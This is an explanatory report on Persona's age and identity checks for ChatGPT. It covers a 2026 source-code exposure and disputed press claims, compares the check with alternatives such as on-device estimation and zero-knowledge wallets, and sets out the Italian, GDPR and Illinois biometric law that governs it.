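The researchers also pointed to a different server, called openai-watchlistdb, whose code was not part of the exposure. They knew of it from public records, and its name suggested that Persona kept a database of watchlists for OpenAI.

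Websites need digital certificates to encrypt their connections, and the issuers record these certificates in public logs. The logs list certificates for openai-watchlistdb from November 2023, renewed every 60 to 90 days for 27 months. OpenAI did not tell users of any identity check until about a year and a half after the first certificate, and the researchers wanted to know whom it had been screening since November 2023.

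Song didn't mention the server in his first emails. When celeste pressed him on it, he apologised for the delay, blaming Persona's contractual duties to clients. He described a simple service that compares a person's name, birth date and country with public sanctions and warning lists, such as the US Treasury's list of people American businesses are barred from dealing with. He said it stores nothing that OpenAI sends and has no code for processing faces. He said OpenAI had its own copy because of the size of its business.

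Outsiders can confirm only the server's existence, age and address. As celeste pointed out, a server that stores data looks the same over a network as one that doesn't. Persona's service returns possible matches to OpenAI, but Song didn't say what OpenAI does with them or how long it keeps them.

No published evidence links the server to age checks, and it existed almost two years before OpenAI announced age prediction. Song also said that businesses often screen "unverified profiles", meaning people who haven't yet proved who they are. OpenAI may therefore have screened the nurse's account details long before it mistook her for a teenager, and refusing the age check would not have prevented that.

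Neither company has said that it sends the results of age checks to this server, and the exposed files don't show that either does. A link would be technically easy after an ID check, which gives Persona a name, a birth date and usually a country, but a selfie alone provides none of these.

Song wrote that more than 99 per cent of the matches in Persona's watchlist and politician screening are false, because the comparison uses so few details. That figure is a share of the matches, not of all the people screened. Just 20 names on the watchlists cause over 40 per cent of the false matches. Someone who shares a name and birth date with a sanctioned person could still have trouble, whether or not they take an age check.

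### Did Persona report ChatGPT users to the US Treasury?

In the most serious allegation, DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users’ crypto addresses with federal agencies* reported, citing the researchers, that the passport photo and selfie of someone verifying with OpenAI went "directly to government agencies". The exposed code included a tool for filing the reports that banks must send to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when they suspect money laundering, and another for the equivalent Canadian agency, FINTRAC.

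The filing tool doesn't show that anyone filed a report about a ChatGPT user. Song replied that financial institutions use these tools with their own filing credentials. He said Persona has no such credentials and sends neither agency any data it processes for OpenAI. celeste called this the most important sentence in his email but had no way to check it. US law keeps such reports confidential, so outsiders can't look for them either.

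Song's denial is believable because reporting duties of this kind fall mainly on financial businesses. But it covers only what goes through Persona, not data that OpenAI may have to give to authorities.

The code also let users tag reports with names such as Project Shadow and Project Legion, which are Canadian partnerships between banks and public authorities. Project Shadow targets child sexual abuse material, and Project Legion targets money laundering through the cannabis trade. Some readers thought the names sounded like secret American intelligence programmes.

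### Does Persona work for federal agencies?

The name of the government domain led people to suspect that federal agencies were already using Persona. Song said that none were, and that Persona was seeking contracts only to protect the accounts of federal employees. He also said Persona had no relationship with the immigration enforcement agency ICE or with Palantir.

Outsiders can partly test this, because the US government publishes most of its contracts. L33tz found no sign that Persona held any. That is not complete proof, since agencies can also buy software through resellers such as Carahsoft, which now promotes Persona to the public sector.

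In June 2026, Persona still had no official federal customers, according to FedTech's *Why Pivot To Serve the Federal Government, and Why Now?* (2026). But it was in talks with several agencies about services for the public, particularly account recovery and eligibility for benefits. This goes beyond the employee accounts that Song mentioned four months earlier, so either Persona's plans had grown or his description had been too narrow.

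Persona works for state and local governments. In Georgia, for example, people who want to transfer a property deed online have to verify their identity through Persona. Song's emails denied only federal work, so *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) was too broad in reporting that he had denied any ties to "the government".

PiunikaWeb noted that Persona's government and consumer platforms use the same code. This is consistent with Harris's account, but it doesn't mean the platforms share data, because separate platforms can run the same software and keep their data apart.

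### The Onyx name

The researchers found a subdomain called "onyx" on Persona's government domain and asked whether it was connected to Fivecast ONYX, a surveillance tool that ICE bought for $4.2 million in 2023. The tool collects material from social media and the dark web and gives people risk scores.

They found no mention of Fivecast, ICE or immigration enforcement in the files, and said so in their post. Song replied that an engineer had named the subdomain after a colleague's favourite Pokémon. Harris added that the Pokémon, whose name is actually spelled Onix, is made of boulders, which suited a system of several connected machines.

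Song sent screenshots of internal messages to support this, but celeste couldn't verify them and noted that staff could have written some of them after the post appeared. No one outside Persona can prove why an engineer chose a name. Still, the only evidence for a connection was a common word, even though the researchers had the files and could search them for more.

### Was it a government server?

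Many articles described the exposed server as "government-authorized". The phrase refers to FedRAMP, a programme that assesses the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. A company with FedRAMP authorisation still runs its own servers, and the authorisation gives the government no access to its customers' data.

If this server had been through an assessment, the assessors or Persona's later controls had missed an obvious mistake. Song said that the assessors had examined a separate system without public source maps, and Harris said that the test server was isolated from that system. celeste agreed that this would make the mistake less serious. The public can look up Persona's FedRAMP status but can't check which machines the assessors inspected.

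Persona had held FedRAMP authorisation at the Low level, for systems where a breach would do limited harm, since October 2025, but its own statements in February 2026 caused some confusion. Song wrote that the company was "working through the FedRAMP process", and Harris wrote that it was pursuing authorisation. They were probably referring to the stricter Moderate level, which Persona received on 10 April 2026.

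That approval is some evidence that Persona's government product is secure. It doesn't cover the settings OpenAI chose for ChatGPT, and it can't confirm what Song said about them.

### Where press accounts went too far

The most common mistake was to treat a list of possible checks as a record of checks run on users. L33tz wrote that the software performs 269 checks once a user verifies their identity. Gioino wrote much the same, but also quoted Song's explanation that the checks are options. In June, four months after Song's emails, *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* (Wright, 2026) still reported that researchers had found Persona "checking users' private biometric data against government watchlists", although they had only found code that could do this.

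The researchers were partly responsible. In a passage of their first post that DL News quoted, they wrote that anyone who uploaded a selfie to use a chatbot was now being compared with "every politician" on earth. They had no evidence that OpenAI used that feature, and Song later denied that it did. They also suggested, based on little more than its name, that openai-watchlistdb was a watchlist of all OpenAI's users.

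No one broke into Persona's systems, and no personal data came to light. Techdirt's *Hackers Expose The Massive Surveillance Stack Hiding Inside Your “Age Verification” Check* (2026) nevertheless presented the case as another breach of age-check data, and told users that there was now a "permanent risk score" for them somewhere. The same article quotes a maximum retention period of three years, so even if such a score existed, it would not be permanent.

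Several accounts also confused the servers. The Blaze placed the code "in OpenAI", though it was Persona's code on a Persona server. L33tz described openai-watchlistdb as the exposed domain, but the source maps were on the onyx subdomain. DL News dated the reporting tools to November 2023, when the first certificate for openai-watchlistdb appeared, but that date doesn't show when Persona wrote the tools.

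### What remains unanswered

By celeste's count, Song answered six of the 18 questions fully and three in part, and left nine unanswered. Several of the open questions could affect people who verify their age for ChatGPT:

- What makes a face a "suspicious entity"?
- What do two experimental models do with selfies and IDs?
- How often does the liveness check label a real person "High Risk" and recommend rejection?
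- Do users learn that the software can compare their faces with those of public figures?
- Which personal data can the AI assistant for Persona's clients see?
- Did security assessors review encryption keys that a comment in the code described as "depending on obfuscation"?

For misclassified adults, the liveness question matters most in practice, because a false alarm could use up one of their limited attempts. The question about encryption keys also deserves an answer, since Harris wrote that the frontend contains no secrets or credentials. The comment doesn't prove him wrong, because code can refer to a key without containing it.

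Other questions concern Persona's wider business, such as which federal agencies it is negotiating with, why it blocks users in Ukraine, and whether it has assessed its compliance with Illinois's law on face data. celeste also asked whether police can obtain data about people a client screens and rejects. Song didn't say, though Persona's privacy terms provide for warrants and subpoenas.

Persona promised to link to a third part of the researchers' series when it came out, and celeste offered to write one if Song answered the remaining questions. No third part seems to have come out. Later, celeste, also known as vmfunc, announced a talk on the findings at Easterhegg, a German hacker conference. The talk's published summary repeats the main points of the first post and adds no new evidence.

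No outside auditor appears to have published a review of Persona's settings for ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't respond to DL News at the time and doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the exposure since. Song said his contracts limit what he can reveal about a client, so OpenAI is better placed to settle the matter by publishing the list of checks it has switched on for age verification.

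## Is an outside company the safest way to check age?

An outside company is probably a safer place for a passport photo than the chatbot company, because it keeps the ID away from the user's chats. But checks that run entirely on the user's phone and digital wallets that reveal only that someone is over 18 are safer still, because they expose less. Other platforms already use some of these methods, but OpenAI's help pages name only Persona as a way for flagged adults to lift the restrictions.

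### The case for a specialist

People tell ChatGPT about their health, money and relationships. If OpenAI also stored their passport photos, a single intruder could take both and connect a face and a legal name to years of conversations. When Persona does the check, a breach of either company alone would not expose both the chats and the ID, provided OpenAI has no access to the images.

In a February 2026 post, *Getting Global Age Assurance Right*, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, technology chief of the chat platform Discord, described outside vendors as a "wall" between Discord and its users' personal information. He wrote that the vendor tells Discord only the user's age group and can't connect the person's identity to a Discord account. OpenAI's arrangement provides less separation because Persona can send OpenAI a user's full date of birth.

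*Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), a technical assessment from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describes a similar division. The vendor learns who someone is and which service they want to use, but not what they do there. However, nothing technical stops the vendor and the service from matching their records, and users can't check whether this happens. The division therefore depends on contracts and on the companies' honesty.

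Specialists also have skills that most platforms lack. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), a March review by four researchers in Germany, predicts that outside companies will do most age checks because the work is so technical.

### The case against

A vendor with thousands of clients is an attractive target. Someone who broke into Persona might find recent images from ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit users in one place.

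The number of people whose images a thief could steal would depend mostly on how quickly the vendor deletes them. If a vendor handles a million checks a day and deletes images after an hour, a thief would find images of about 42,000 people. If it keeps them for seven days, the number rises to 7 million, and if it keeps them for a year, to 365 million. Prompt deletion therefore protects users of a shared vendor better than almost anything else, but outsiders can't confirm that Persona does it.

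Users also don't choose the vendor. Rescorla and colleagues point out that people must trust a company they may never have dealt with, and often have no real alternative if they want access. Most ChatGPT users are under less pressure because they can keep the teen experience instead of verifying their age.

Surveys cited by Lueks and colleagues suggest that people distrust platforms with their data but don't necessarily prefer a private vendor. In one survey, fewer than 5 per cent of Australian adults fully trusted online platforms to store their information securely. In another, Australians thought the government was best placed to handle age checks.

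The review's main objection to vendors is that they learn which services people use. If a bank or vendor checks a customer's age when she opens a gambling site, it learns that she gambles. This matters less for ChatGPT, since about a billion people use it and Persona normally checks an adult only once. But Persona's other clients include very different services, and someone who uses several of them may have to trust Persona to keep those records separate.

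### The breach at Discord's support contractor

The best-known leak of IDs from age checks happened at Discord in September 2025, before it tried Persona. An intruder got into its customer service platform between 20 and 22 September "through a compromised vendor device", according to Discord's *Notice of Data Incident*, a letter to affected users. Discord discovered on 25 September that the intruder had reached users' data.

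Discord estimated that a breach involving third-party customer service may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users. The intruder wanted a ransom, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). Support staff used the photos to review age appeals, so the victims probably included adults in much the same position as those whom ChatGPT mistakes for teenagers. According to TechRadar's *Discord reveals more on data breach*, the attackers claimed that the breach affected 5.5 million users and exposed 2.1 million ID photos, but Discord disputed this.

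Discord blamed the breach on 5CA, a customer service contractor. Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked* quotes a statement in which 5CA denied that the incident involved its systems or that it had handled any government IDs for Discord. 5CA said "human error" might be the cause. Both accounts could be partly true if the intruder used a support worker's device to enter a platform that 5CA didn't run.

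Persona wasn't the contractor, and Discord's trial of Persona began about four months later. Discord says none of its age-check vendors was involved in the incident.

The breach is evidence against giving IDs to outside companies in general, but it also supports using specialists. The stolen records could include a username, an IP address and messages to support staff as well as an ID photo, a combination that a separate age-check vendor is supposed to prevent. In *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, called dedicated vendors an improvement on sending IDs through a support system. But it still expects such data to leak through hacks, misconfigurations or retention mistakes.

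Persona's own incident in February 2026 began with a misconfiguration and involved code, not users' images. So neither that incident nor the one at Discord shows that anyone stole users' images from Persona.

Adults who appeal a failed ChatGPT age check by writing to OpenAI's support team shouldn't attach a picture of their ID unless OpenAI gives them a secure way to send it.

### Discord's short trial of Persona

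In January 2026 Discord tested Persona on a limited number of users in the UK. Gioino found an archived notice telling them that their information would be stored for up to seven days and that, for ID checks, everything on the document except the photo and date of birth would be blurred. Elsewhere, Discord was telling users that face scans never left their devices.

Song told Gioino that Persona had in fact deleted the data immediately after each check. ChatGPT users have received the same two promises, which suggests that seven days is Persona's usual limit rather than one OpenAI requested.

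MediaPost's *Discord Ditches Age-Verification Partner Following User Backlash* reports that users objected because Discord had named Persona as a partner only in a notice it later deleted, and because Persona's privacy policy said it might collect personal data from outside databases and government records. They also disliked that Peter Thiel's Founders Fund had invested in Persona. The complaints about disclosure and data collection were stronger, because they concerned what Discord told people and what Persona could do with their information.

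The trial lasted less than a month. Both companies told Gioino that it had ended before researchers found Persona's code, so the exposure can't have been why it ended. Vishnevskiy wrote that Discord now required facial age estimation to run entirely on the user's device, and that Persona "did not meet that bar". Biometric Update's *Arkansas lawsuit links Roblox, Discord as ‘two-stage predatory pipeline’* attributed the ending to users' objections. Both explanations can be true, because Discord announced its rule in response to complaints. Persona's selfie check for ChatGPT would probably fail the same rule, because Persona normally estimates age on its own servers.

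Roblox kept Persona, whose face and ID checks Malwarebytes described as the core of the system that decides who may chat on Roblox. Roblox was already a client by February, although Biometric Update wrote in June that it had "just announced" it was testing Persona. Roblox is also under legal pressure to check ages, and has paid more than $11 million each to Alabama, West Virginia and Nevada to settle claims that it failed to protect children.

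Discord postponed its worldwide rollout and relaunched it in September 2026 with more choice. Discord says it can place more than 90 per cent of users in an age group without asking them for anything. The others may be able to use a credit card or let Apple or Google share their age range, depending on their region and device. For card checks, the company k-ID passes the details to the payment company Stripe. Neither k-ID nor Discord sees the card number, though Stripe keeps the last four digits.

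Discord still relies on outside companies, but it lets users choose which one to use. OpenAI could do the same. Rescorla and colleagues recommend letting people pick the most private method available to them, because this protects privacy better than making everyone try the methods in a fixed order.

### How the alternatives compare

The table compares Persona's kind of check with four alternatives.

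| Method | Who receives the face or ID | What the service learns | Accuracy near 18 | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online check by a vendor | The vendor | An age, age group or date of birth | High with an ID, weak with a selfie | ChatGPT, Roblox |
| Face estimate on the user's device | No one, if it works as described | An age group | Weak, as with any selfie | Discord |
| Age signal from Apple or Google | Perhaps Apple or Google | An age range | Depends on how they established the age | Discord and some other apps |
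| Digital ID wallet | The organisation that issues the ID | Only "over 18", if well designed | High | Few places so far |
| EU age-verification app | Depends on who confirms the age | Only "over 18", but someone may be able to trace the proof | High if it relies on official records | Pilots in five EU countries in March 2026 |

Lueks and colleagues rate the reliability of ID checks as high and that of face estimates and guesses from behaviour as low to medium. They advise against having a third party check faces or IDs online because it risks tracking and profiling. They recommend doing these checks on the user's device or through a digital wallet.

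By this standard, the Persona check is the part of ChatGPT's system that most needs replacing. The reviewers accept that a platform may estimate age from data it already has, as OpenAI does, because this doesn't involve another company. But they consider such estimates very invasive, and suggest that the estimates may work better for identifying who needs a more precise check.

The review ranks parental controls first overall, device-based checks second and wallets third, but parental controls don't help an adult whom ChatGPT has mistaken for a teenager. The reviewers argue that minors can get around intrusive checks about as easily as gentler ones, so a slightly less reliable method with far fewer side effects is the better choice. They acknowledge that people who weigh protection and participation differently may disagree.

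In *Performance learnings from deployed age assurance technologies*, a set of slides on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, Persona's chief executive, Song, rated selfies "High" for coverage, assurance and ease of use in adult age checks. He rated digital IDs high for assurance but low for coverage. His high ratings for selfies are hard to reconcile with Persona's results for young adults in the Australian trial. But he is right about the low coverage of digital IDs. Rescorla and colleagues also found that people in most places can't yet add an ID to their phone and use it to prove their age.

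### Checks on the phone and signals from app stores

In an on-device check, the age estimation software runs on the user's phone, which sends only the result. Incode, a competitor of Persona, launched one in July 2026. It sends the estimated age and some data for detecting tampering, but no image of the face, according to *Incode launches on-device age checks for platforms* (Salivio, 2026). Discord was testing it at the time and already used on-device estimation from another company, Privately.

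Checking age on the user's device removes most of the privacy risk but not the errors. Incode's *The first on-device age assurance solution* claims a mean absolute error of 1.08 to 1.19 years, which is lower than Persona's in the Australian trial. Even with an error that small, a 19-year-old can fail the check and would then need another way to prove their age.

The service also has to trust a result from a device that the user controls. Injection attacks are easier on computers, where people can usually install any software. Rescorla and colleagues say a service could accept face checks only from locked-down devices, but then it couldn't offer them on the web. ChatGPT users would then have to verify in the mobile app.

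Apple and Google can also tell an app a user's age range. Biometric Update's *Google publishes guidance on Play Age Signals API* explains that Google's system normally gives one of four ranges: 0 to 12, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. It works only where the law requires Google to provide this information.

With these signals, one age check can serve many apps, and none of them needs to receive a selfie or an ID. But Apple or Google must first find out the user's age. Google is introducing facial age estimation in its app store, so some users will give their selfie to Google instead of Persona. Apple accepts a driver's licence, a credit card or a digital ID made from a US passport for some of its adult checks, according to Biometric Update's *Digital wallets move deeper into IDs, age verification as rollouts expand*. Lueks and colleagues warn that relying on the two companies would give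 them even more market power.

### How a wallet can prove that someone is over 18

A digital ID wallet is an app that stores official information in a form that other computers can check. If OpenAI accepted a well-designed wallet, the nurse from the earlier example could prove her age as follows:

1. Her phone contacts an organisation that can confirm her age, such as a government agency or her bank.
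2. The organisation issues a credential, which is a digital file containing details such as her name and date of birth. It adds a digital signature that others can check but can't forge, and her wallet stores the file.
3. When ChatGPT asks whether she is an adult, her wallet calculates a proof that it holds a credential with a valid signature, and that the date of birth in it is at least 18 years ago.
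4. OpenAI checks the proof. It learns that she is over 18 but doesn't see her name, her date of birth or the credential itself. It doesn't need to contact the issuer.

This is called a zero-knowledge proof. A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that a colour-blind man can't tell apart. He hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. A friend who sees colour can always say whether he swapped them. Someone guessing would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts, so the man soon accepts that the balls are different, but he still doesn't know which one is red. A wallet uses mathematics to do something similar with a date of birth.

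Lueks and colleagues list three properties that a private wallet needs. "Selective disclosure" means the wallet can reveal one fact and hide the rest. "Issuer unlinkability" means the issuer can't see where people use their credentials, so a bank wouldn't learn that a customer had visited a gambling site. "Verifier unlinkability" means websites can't use the proofs to recognise a returning visitor. Cryptographers have had methods with all three properties since the early 2000s, and the EU requires these properties in its planned digital identity wallet.

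### What can still go wrong with a wallet

Some designs leave out part of this protection because it is complicated to build. Instead, an issuer can give the wallet a batch of single-use vouchers, each with a serial number and a statement that the holder is over 18. A website learns nothing else from a voucher, and can't recognise someone who uses a new one each time. But the issuer may know which serial numbers it gave to whom, in which case it and the website could identify the visitor by comparing records.

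Lueks and colleagues found in March 2026 that the EU's age-verification app, also known as the "mini wallet", didn't guarantee unlinkability. Google has proposed a different method that creates a proof directly from the data in a modern passport or ID card, without a separate issuer. The reviewers thought it promising enough to describe, but noted that it was highly complex and that other experts hadn't yet verified it.

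Even perfect cryptography can't verify who is holding the phone. An older sister could add her genuine credential to her teenage brother's wallet or lend him her phone. Services could ask for a new selfie every time, but that would bring back the privacy problem the wallet was supposed to solve.

Wallets also don't help people who have no official ID or suitable phone. If these people have to use a vendor instead, they will get less privacy than wallet users. The same technology could check nationality or residence status, so governments and companies might later use it to exclude people for reasons other than age.

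If ChatGPT accepted the wallet, the nurse wouldn't have to send her face or passport to Persona, or her exact date of birth to OpenAI. But OpenAI would still have her email address and her chats, so she wouldn't be anonymous.

### What digital-rights and child-safety groups want

EFF urges companies to stop adding age checks that the law doesn't require. It argues that no current method is private, available to everyone and consistently accurate. It also worries that people who depend on anonymity, such as abuse survivors and political dissidents, may leave a service or speak less freely if they have to show an ID. It advises people who face a check anyway to submit as little sensitive data as possible, look for evidence of independent security audits, and watch what appears in the background of a selfie.

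Child-safety advocates worry more about services that don't know which users are children. 5Rights Foundation, a British children's rights group, says in *What happens once you know it's a child?* that age assurance, done properly, is a key step towards a digital world that respects children's rights. It adds that companies must also take responsibility for the children they recognise.

Some American officials have gone further and taken platforms to court. The Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Sues Online Platform Discord* (2026) announced a lawsuit in May that cited Discord's "lack of age verification". Arkansas made a similar complaint when it sued Discord and Roblox. These lawsuits came within a few months of a backlash from Discord users who thought the company was checking too much.

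Single-use tokens may be easier for both sides to accept, because they let a platform restrict access by age without collecting IDs itself. In an Australian study cited by Lueks and colleagues, people in all age groups felt more comfortable with these tokens than with any other method.

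## What does the law require of this check?

OpenAI says it makes age checks compulsory in "some locations" because of legal requirements, but Italy is the only one it names. Users there must pass a check to keep their ChatGPT accounts. Where the law doesn't require a check, OpenAI has chosen to predict users' ages and to offer Persona as a way to correct mistakes.

Privacy law limits the check whether or not it is compulsory. The strictest rules, in the EU and in Illinois, clearly apply when software compares a selfie with the photo on an ID, but they may not apply when it only estimates age from the selfie.

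### How Italy came to require a check

In March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation and on 30 March temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. One of its complaints was that OpenAI offered ChatGPT only to people over 13 but had no filter to keep younger children out.

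Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set the conditions for suspending Italy's ban on ChatGPT. OpenAI first had to ask all users in Italy for their age. By 30 September 2023, it also had to start verifying ages to exclude children under 13 and those aged 13 to 17 without a parent's consent.

OpenAI proposed several methods, including credit card checks and Italy's public digital identity system, and the Garante let the company choose. In September 2023 OpenAI chose Yoti, now one of Persona's competitors. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), users would choose between a selfie, an ID scan with a selfie, and a one-time ID registration in Yoti's app. Yoti guaranteed that it would give OpenAI no data from the check. Persona sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, so the earlier plan was more private on this point.

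After further investigation, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. One breach was launching ChatGPT without any age check. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but the Garante found that the company had no way to make sure they had it. The Garante didn't accept the lack of a common European standard for age checks as an excuse.

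The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that heard OpenAI's challenge, annulled that decision on 18 March. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's data protection authority. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before then, but the court ruled that it should have passed the case to Ireland because it had not yet made a final decision when the Irish base was recognised.

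The court didn't rule on whether OpenAI should have checked ages from the start. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up that complaint and the others.

The check is still compulsory in Italy, although a court annulled the fine. OpenAI doesn't name the rule behind the check, but the most likely source is the Garante's April 2023 order, since the court annulled only the 2024 decision. Italy's 2025 AI law requires a parent's consent for children under 14. OpenAI asks for a parent or guardian for users up to 17 when they recover an account, which fits the 2023 order better. It is less clear how far that order still binds OpenAI now that the Irish authority is in charge.

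### What happens after the Italian deadline

According to OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account because it has been deleted*, users in Italy have 60 days to verify their age, and if they don't, OpenAI disables their account until they do. OpenAI doesn't say there when the 60 days begin, so users should go by the deadline in their own notice.

While the account is active, the check goes through Persona. After OpenAI has deactivated it, the user has to go through Stripe, which checks identities as well as handling payments. There are two ways to start:

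- Try to sign in to ChatGPT and select "Verify your age" on the screen that appears.
- Open OpenAI's Stripe verification link, which works without signing in or finding the original email.

Users must give the email address of their ChatGPT account. If they signed up with Apple's Hide My Email, this is the relay address that Apple created for them. Adults verify themselves, but a parent or guardian must complete the check for users aged 13 to 17, according to OpenAI's *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time*.

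OpenAI's estimate of how long this takes is "a few days" on that page but a few hours in *What happens after I submit my ID for age verification?* Someone who needs the account for work should allow a few days.

The Stripe check restores access but doesn't change the age status that ChatGPT uses. Suppose the nurse from the earlier example lives in Milan, and ChatGPT has mistaken her for a teenager. If she misses the deadline, she has to prove her age to Stripe to get her account back and then to Persona to get the adult version, so two companies will have handled her documents. If she verifies with Persona before the deadline, that one check can both keep her account open and give her the adult version.

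OpenAI doesn't explain why it can't use the Stripe result for both purposes. One possible reason is that the Italian order concerns who may have an account, while OpenAI's own policy determines which version of ChatGPT each user gets.

### Where OpenAI has a choice

OpenAI's European privacy policy gives two possible legal grounds for adapting ChatGPT to a user's age: a legal obligation or, where no specific obligation applies, "legitimate interests". The second ground lets a company process data for its own good reasons if these outweigh the effect on the person.

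An adult's right to object to age prediction depends on the legal basis for it. Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The right doesn't apply when the company is meeting a legal obligation. OpenAI accepts objections to age prediction by email, but it could argue that protecting teenagers is a compelling ground.

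OpenAI suggests that people who don't want ChatGPT to predict their age use the Persona check instead, so they have to accept one kind of data collection to avoid another.

### When a face becomes biometric data under the GDPR

A photo of someone's face is personal data. Under Article 4(14) of the GDPR, it becomes biometric data only when technical processing makes it possible to identify that person or confirm who they are. Article 9 prohibits using biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

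Persona's ID check falls under Article 9, because it uses face measurements to confirm who someone is.

A selfie that Persona uses only to estimate age probably doesn't fall under Article 9 of the GDPR, which restricts the use of biometric data to identify people. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, discusses a similar case in its guidelines on video devices. In it, a shop's cameras estimate customers' age and sex to choose which advertisements to show. The board considers this outside Article 9 as long as the system sorts people into groups and doesn't create templates that could identify them.

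The same reasoning applies to a selfie check if, as Persona says, the measurements it uses to estimate age can't uniquely identify anyone. Article 9 might apply if Persona kept measurements that could be used to recognise the same face later. The rest of the GDPR applies either way, so the companies need a legal ground, must collect no more than necessary and can't keep the selfie indefinitely.

Persona relies on consent for its face measurements, which could be a weak point in Italy. Consent is valid under the GDPR only if people can refuse without detriment. Italian users who refuse lose access to their accounts after 60 days, so a regulator could reasonably doubt that consent is freely given. Article 9 also has an exception for reasons of substantial public interest, but it applies only under a law that provides suitable safeguards. Consent is easier to defend where the check is optional,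 because people who refuse can keep the teen experience.

### Can an adult contest the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human review, give their point of view and contest the result.

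It is uncertain whether this covers an adult whom ChatGPT has mistaken for a teenager. A court might not consider losing violent roleplay and some features as important as being refused a loan, which is a standard example of a significant decision. An Italian adult who can't pass the check and loses years of saved work has a stronger case.

OpenAI probably couldn't avoid Article 22 by arguing that Persona did the calculation. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. Persona's age estimate could play a similar part in OpenAI's decision.

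OpenAI's list of users' rights in Europe includes correcting inaccurate data, restricting its use and complaining to a data protection authority, but it doesn't mention contesting an automated decision. An adult whom ChatGPT treats as 16 could ask for a correction without having to show that the mistake had serious effects. OpenAI might then ask for proof of age, which could send the person back to Persona. Adults who contact OpenAI's support team after a failed check may want to ask explicitly for a person to review the result.

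### What Illinois requires

The United States has no general federal law on face data. The best-known state law is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which lets individuals sue companies. It covers scans of "face geometry", meaning measurements of the face, but not ordinary photographs. Companies that collect such scans must do the following:

- **Notice:** tell the person in writing that they are collecting or storing the data, why, and for how long.
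- **Consent:** get a written release first. An electronic signature has counted since 2024.
- **Deletion schedule:** publish a policy for destroying the data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

They also may not sell the data, and they need consent or another reason set out in the law to pass it on.

This rule is probably the source of the three-year maximum in Persona's terms for general identity checks, which closely follow the Illinois wording.

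People can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if these are higher. They don't have to show that anyone misused their data. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that each scan was a separate violation, so three attempts at the same selfie check could have cost a negligent company $3,000. The law firm Dorsey notes that lawmakers limited damages to one violation per person the following year, so the same three attempts would now cost $1,000.

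The sums can still be large when many people sue together. If a company negligently scanned 10,000 Illinois residents without consent, it could owe $10 million. Dorsey mentions settlements of $92 million over face and voice data in the TikTok app and $100 million over Google's face recognition.

Courts have not settled whether the law covers a scan that can't identify anyone. In 2024 the federal appeals court for California and other western states held, in a case against Meta, that it doesn't. In July 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Illinois revived a suit against the eyewear company Gunnar Optiks over a tool that lets customers try on glasses virtually, according to *Seventh Circuit Revives Illinois Biometric Privacy Class Action Against Gunnar Optiks* (2026), an announcement by DiCello Levitt, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. Much like age estimation, such a tool has to map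 a face but doesn't need to identify the person. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't establish that the company broke the law.

The table summarises how the two laws treat the parts of Persona's check.

| What happens to the face | GDPR | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone takes a photo | Personal data, but not biometric data | Not covered |
| Software estimates an age | Probably outside the special rules for biometric data | Disputed |
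| Software compares a selfie with an ID photo | Special rules apply | Covered |

### Lawsuits over selfie checks

Illinois residents have sued both the companies that run face checks and the businesses that order them. The suit most closely connected to Persona was against Walmart, which chose Persona in 2023 to check the selfies of drivers on its Spark delivery app. According to Biometric Update's *Illinois biometric data privacy lawsuit merry-go-round keeps spinning*, the suit claimed that Walmart had failed to get informed consent. Walmart settled on undisclosed terms, which left open whether the checks had broken the law.

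Other vendors have been sued directly. In March 2024 a user of the cryptocurrency app Phemex filed a proposed class action against Jumio, which had checked his selfie and state ID, as Biometric Update's *Jumio named in BIPA lawsuit over crypto ID verification* reported. An earlier suit against ID.me concerned how long it kept data. A woman had given it a picture of her face because the hospital she worked for required it. ID.me's policy then was to delete data seven and a half years after an account closed, well beyond the Illinois limit, according to Biometric Update's *ID.me finds itself accused of biometric data privacy violation*. ID.me later shortened this to at most three years in most cases, but said the suit had no merit.

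Two suits involve platforms that wanted to keep certain people out. OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, was sued in 2021 over the selfies it used to check its creators' age and identity, according to Biometric Update's *OnlyFans sued over biometric data privacy allegations*. Wood (2025) reported in *Tea Dating App Hit With BIPA Suit Over Photo Verifications* that three users sued Tea, a dating-safety app, in August 2025 over face scans in its identity check. News reports of the Jumio, ID.me, OnlyFans and Tea suits cover only their early stages, so they show what a company can be sued for, not how a court will rule.

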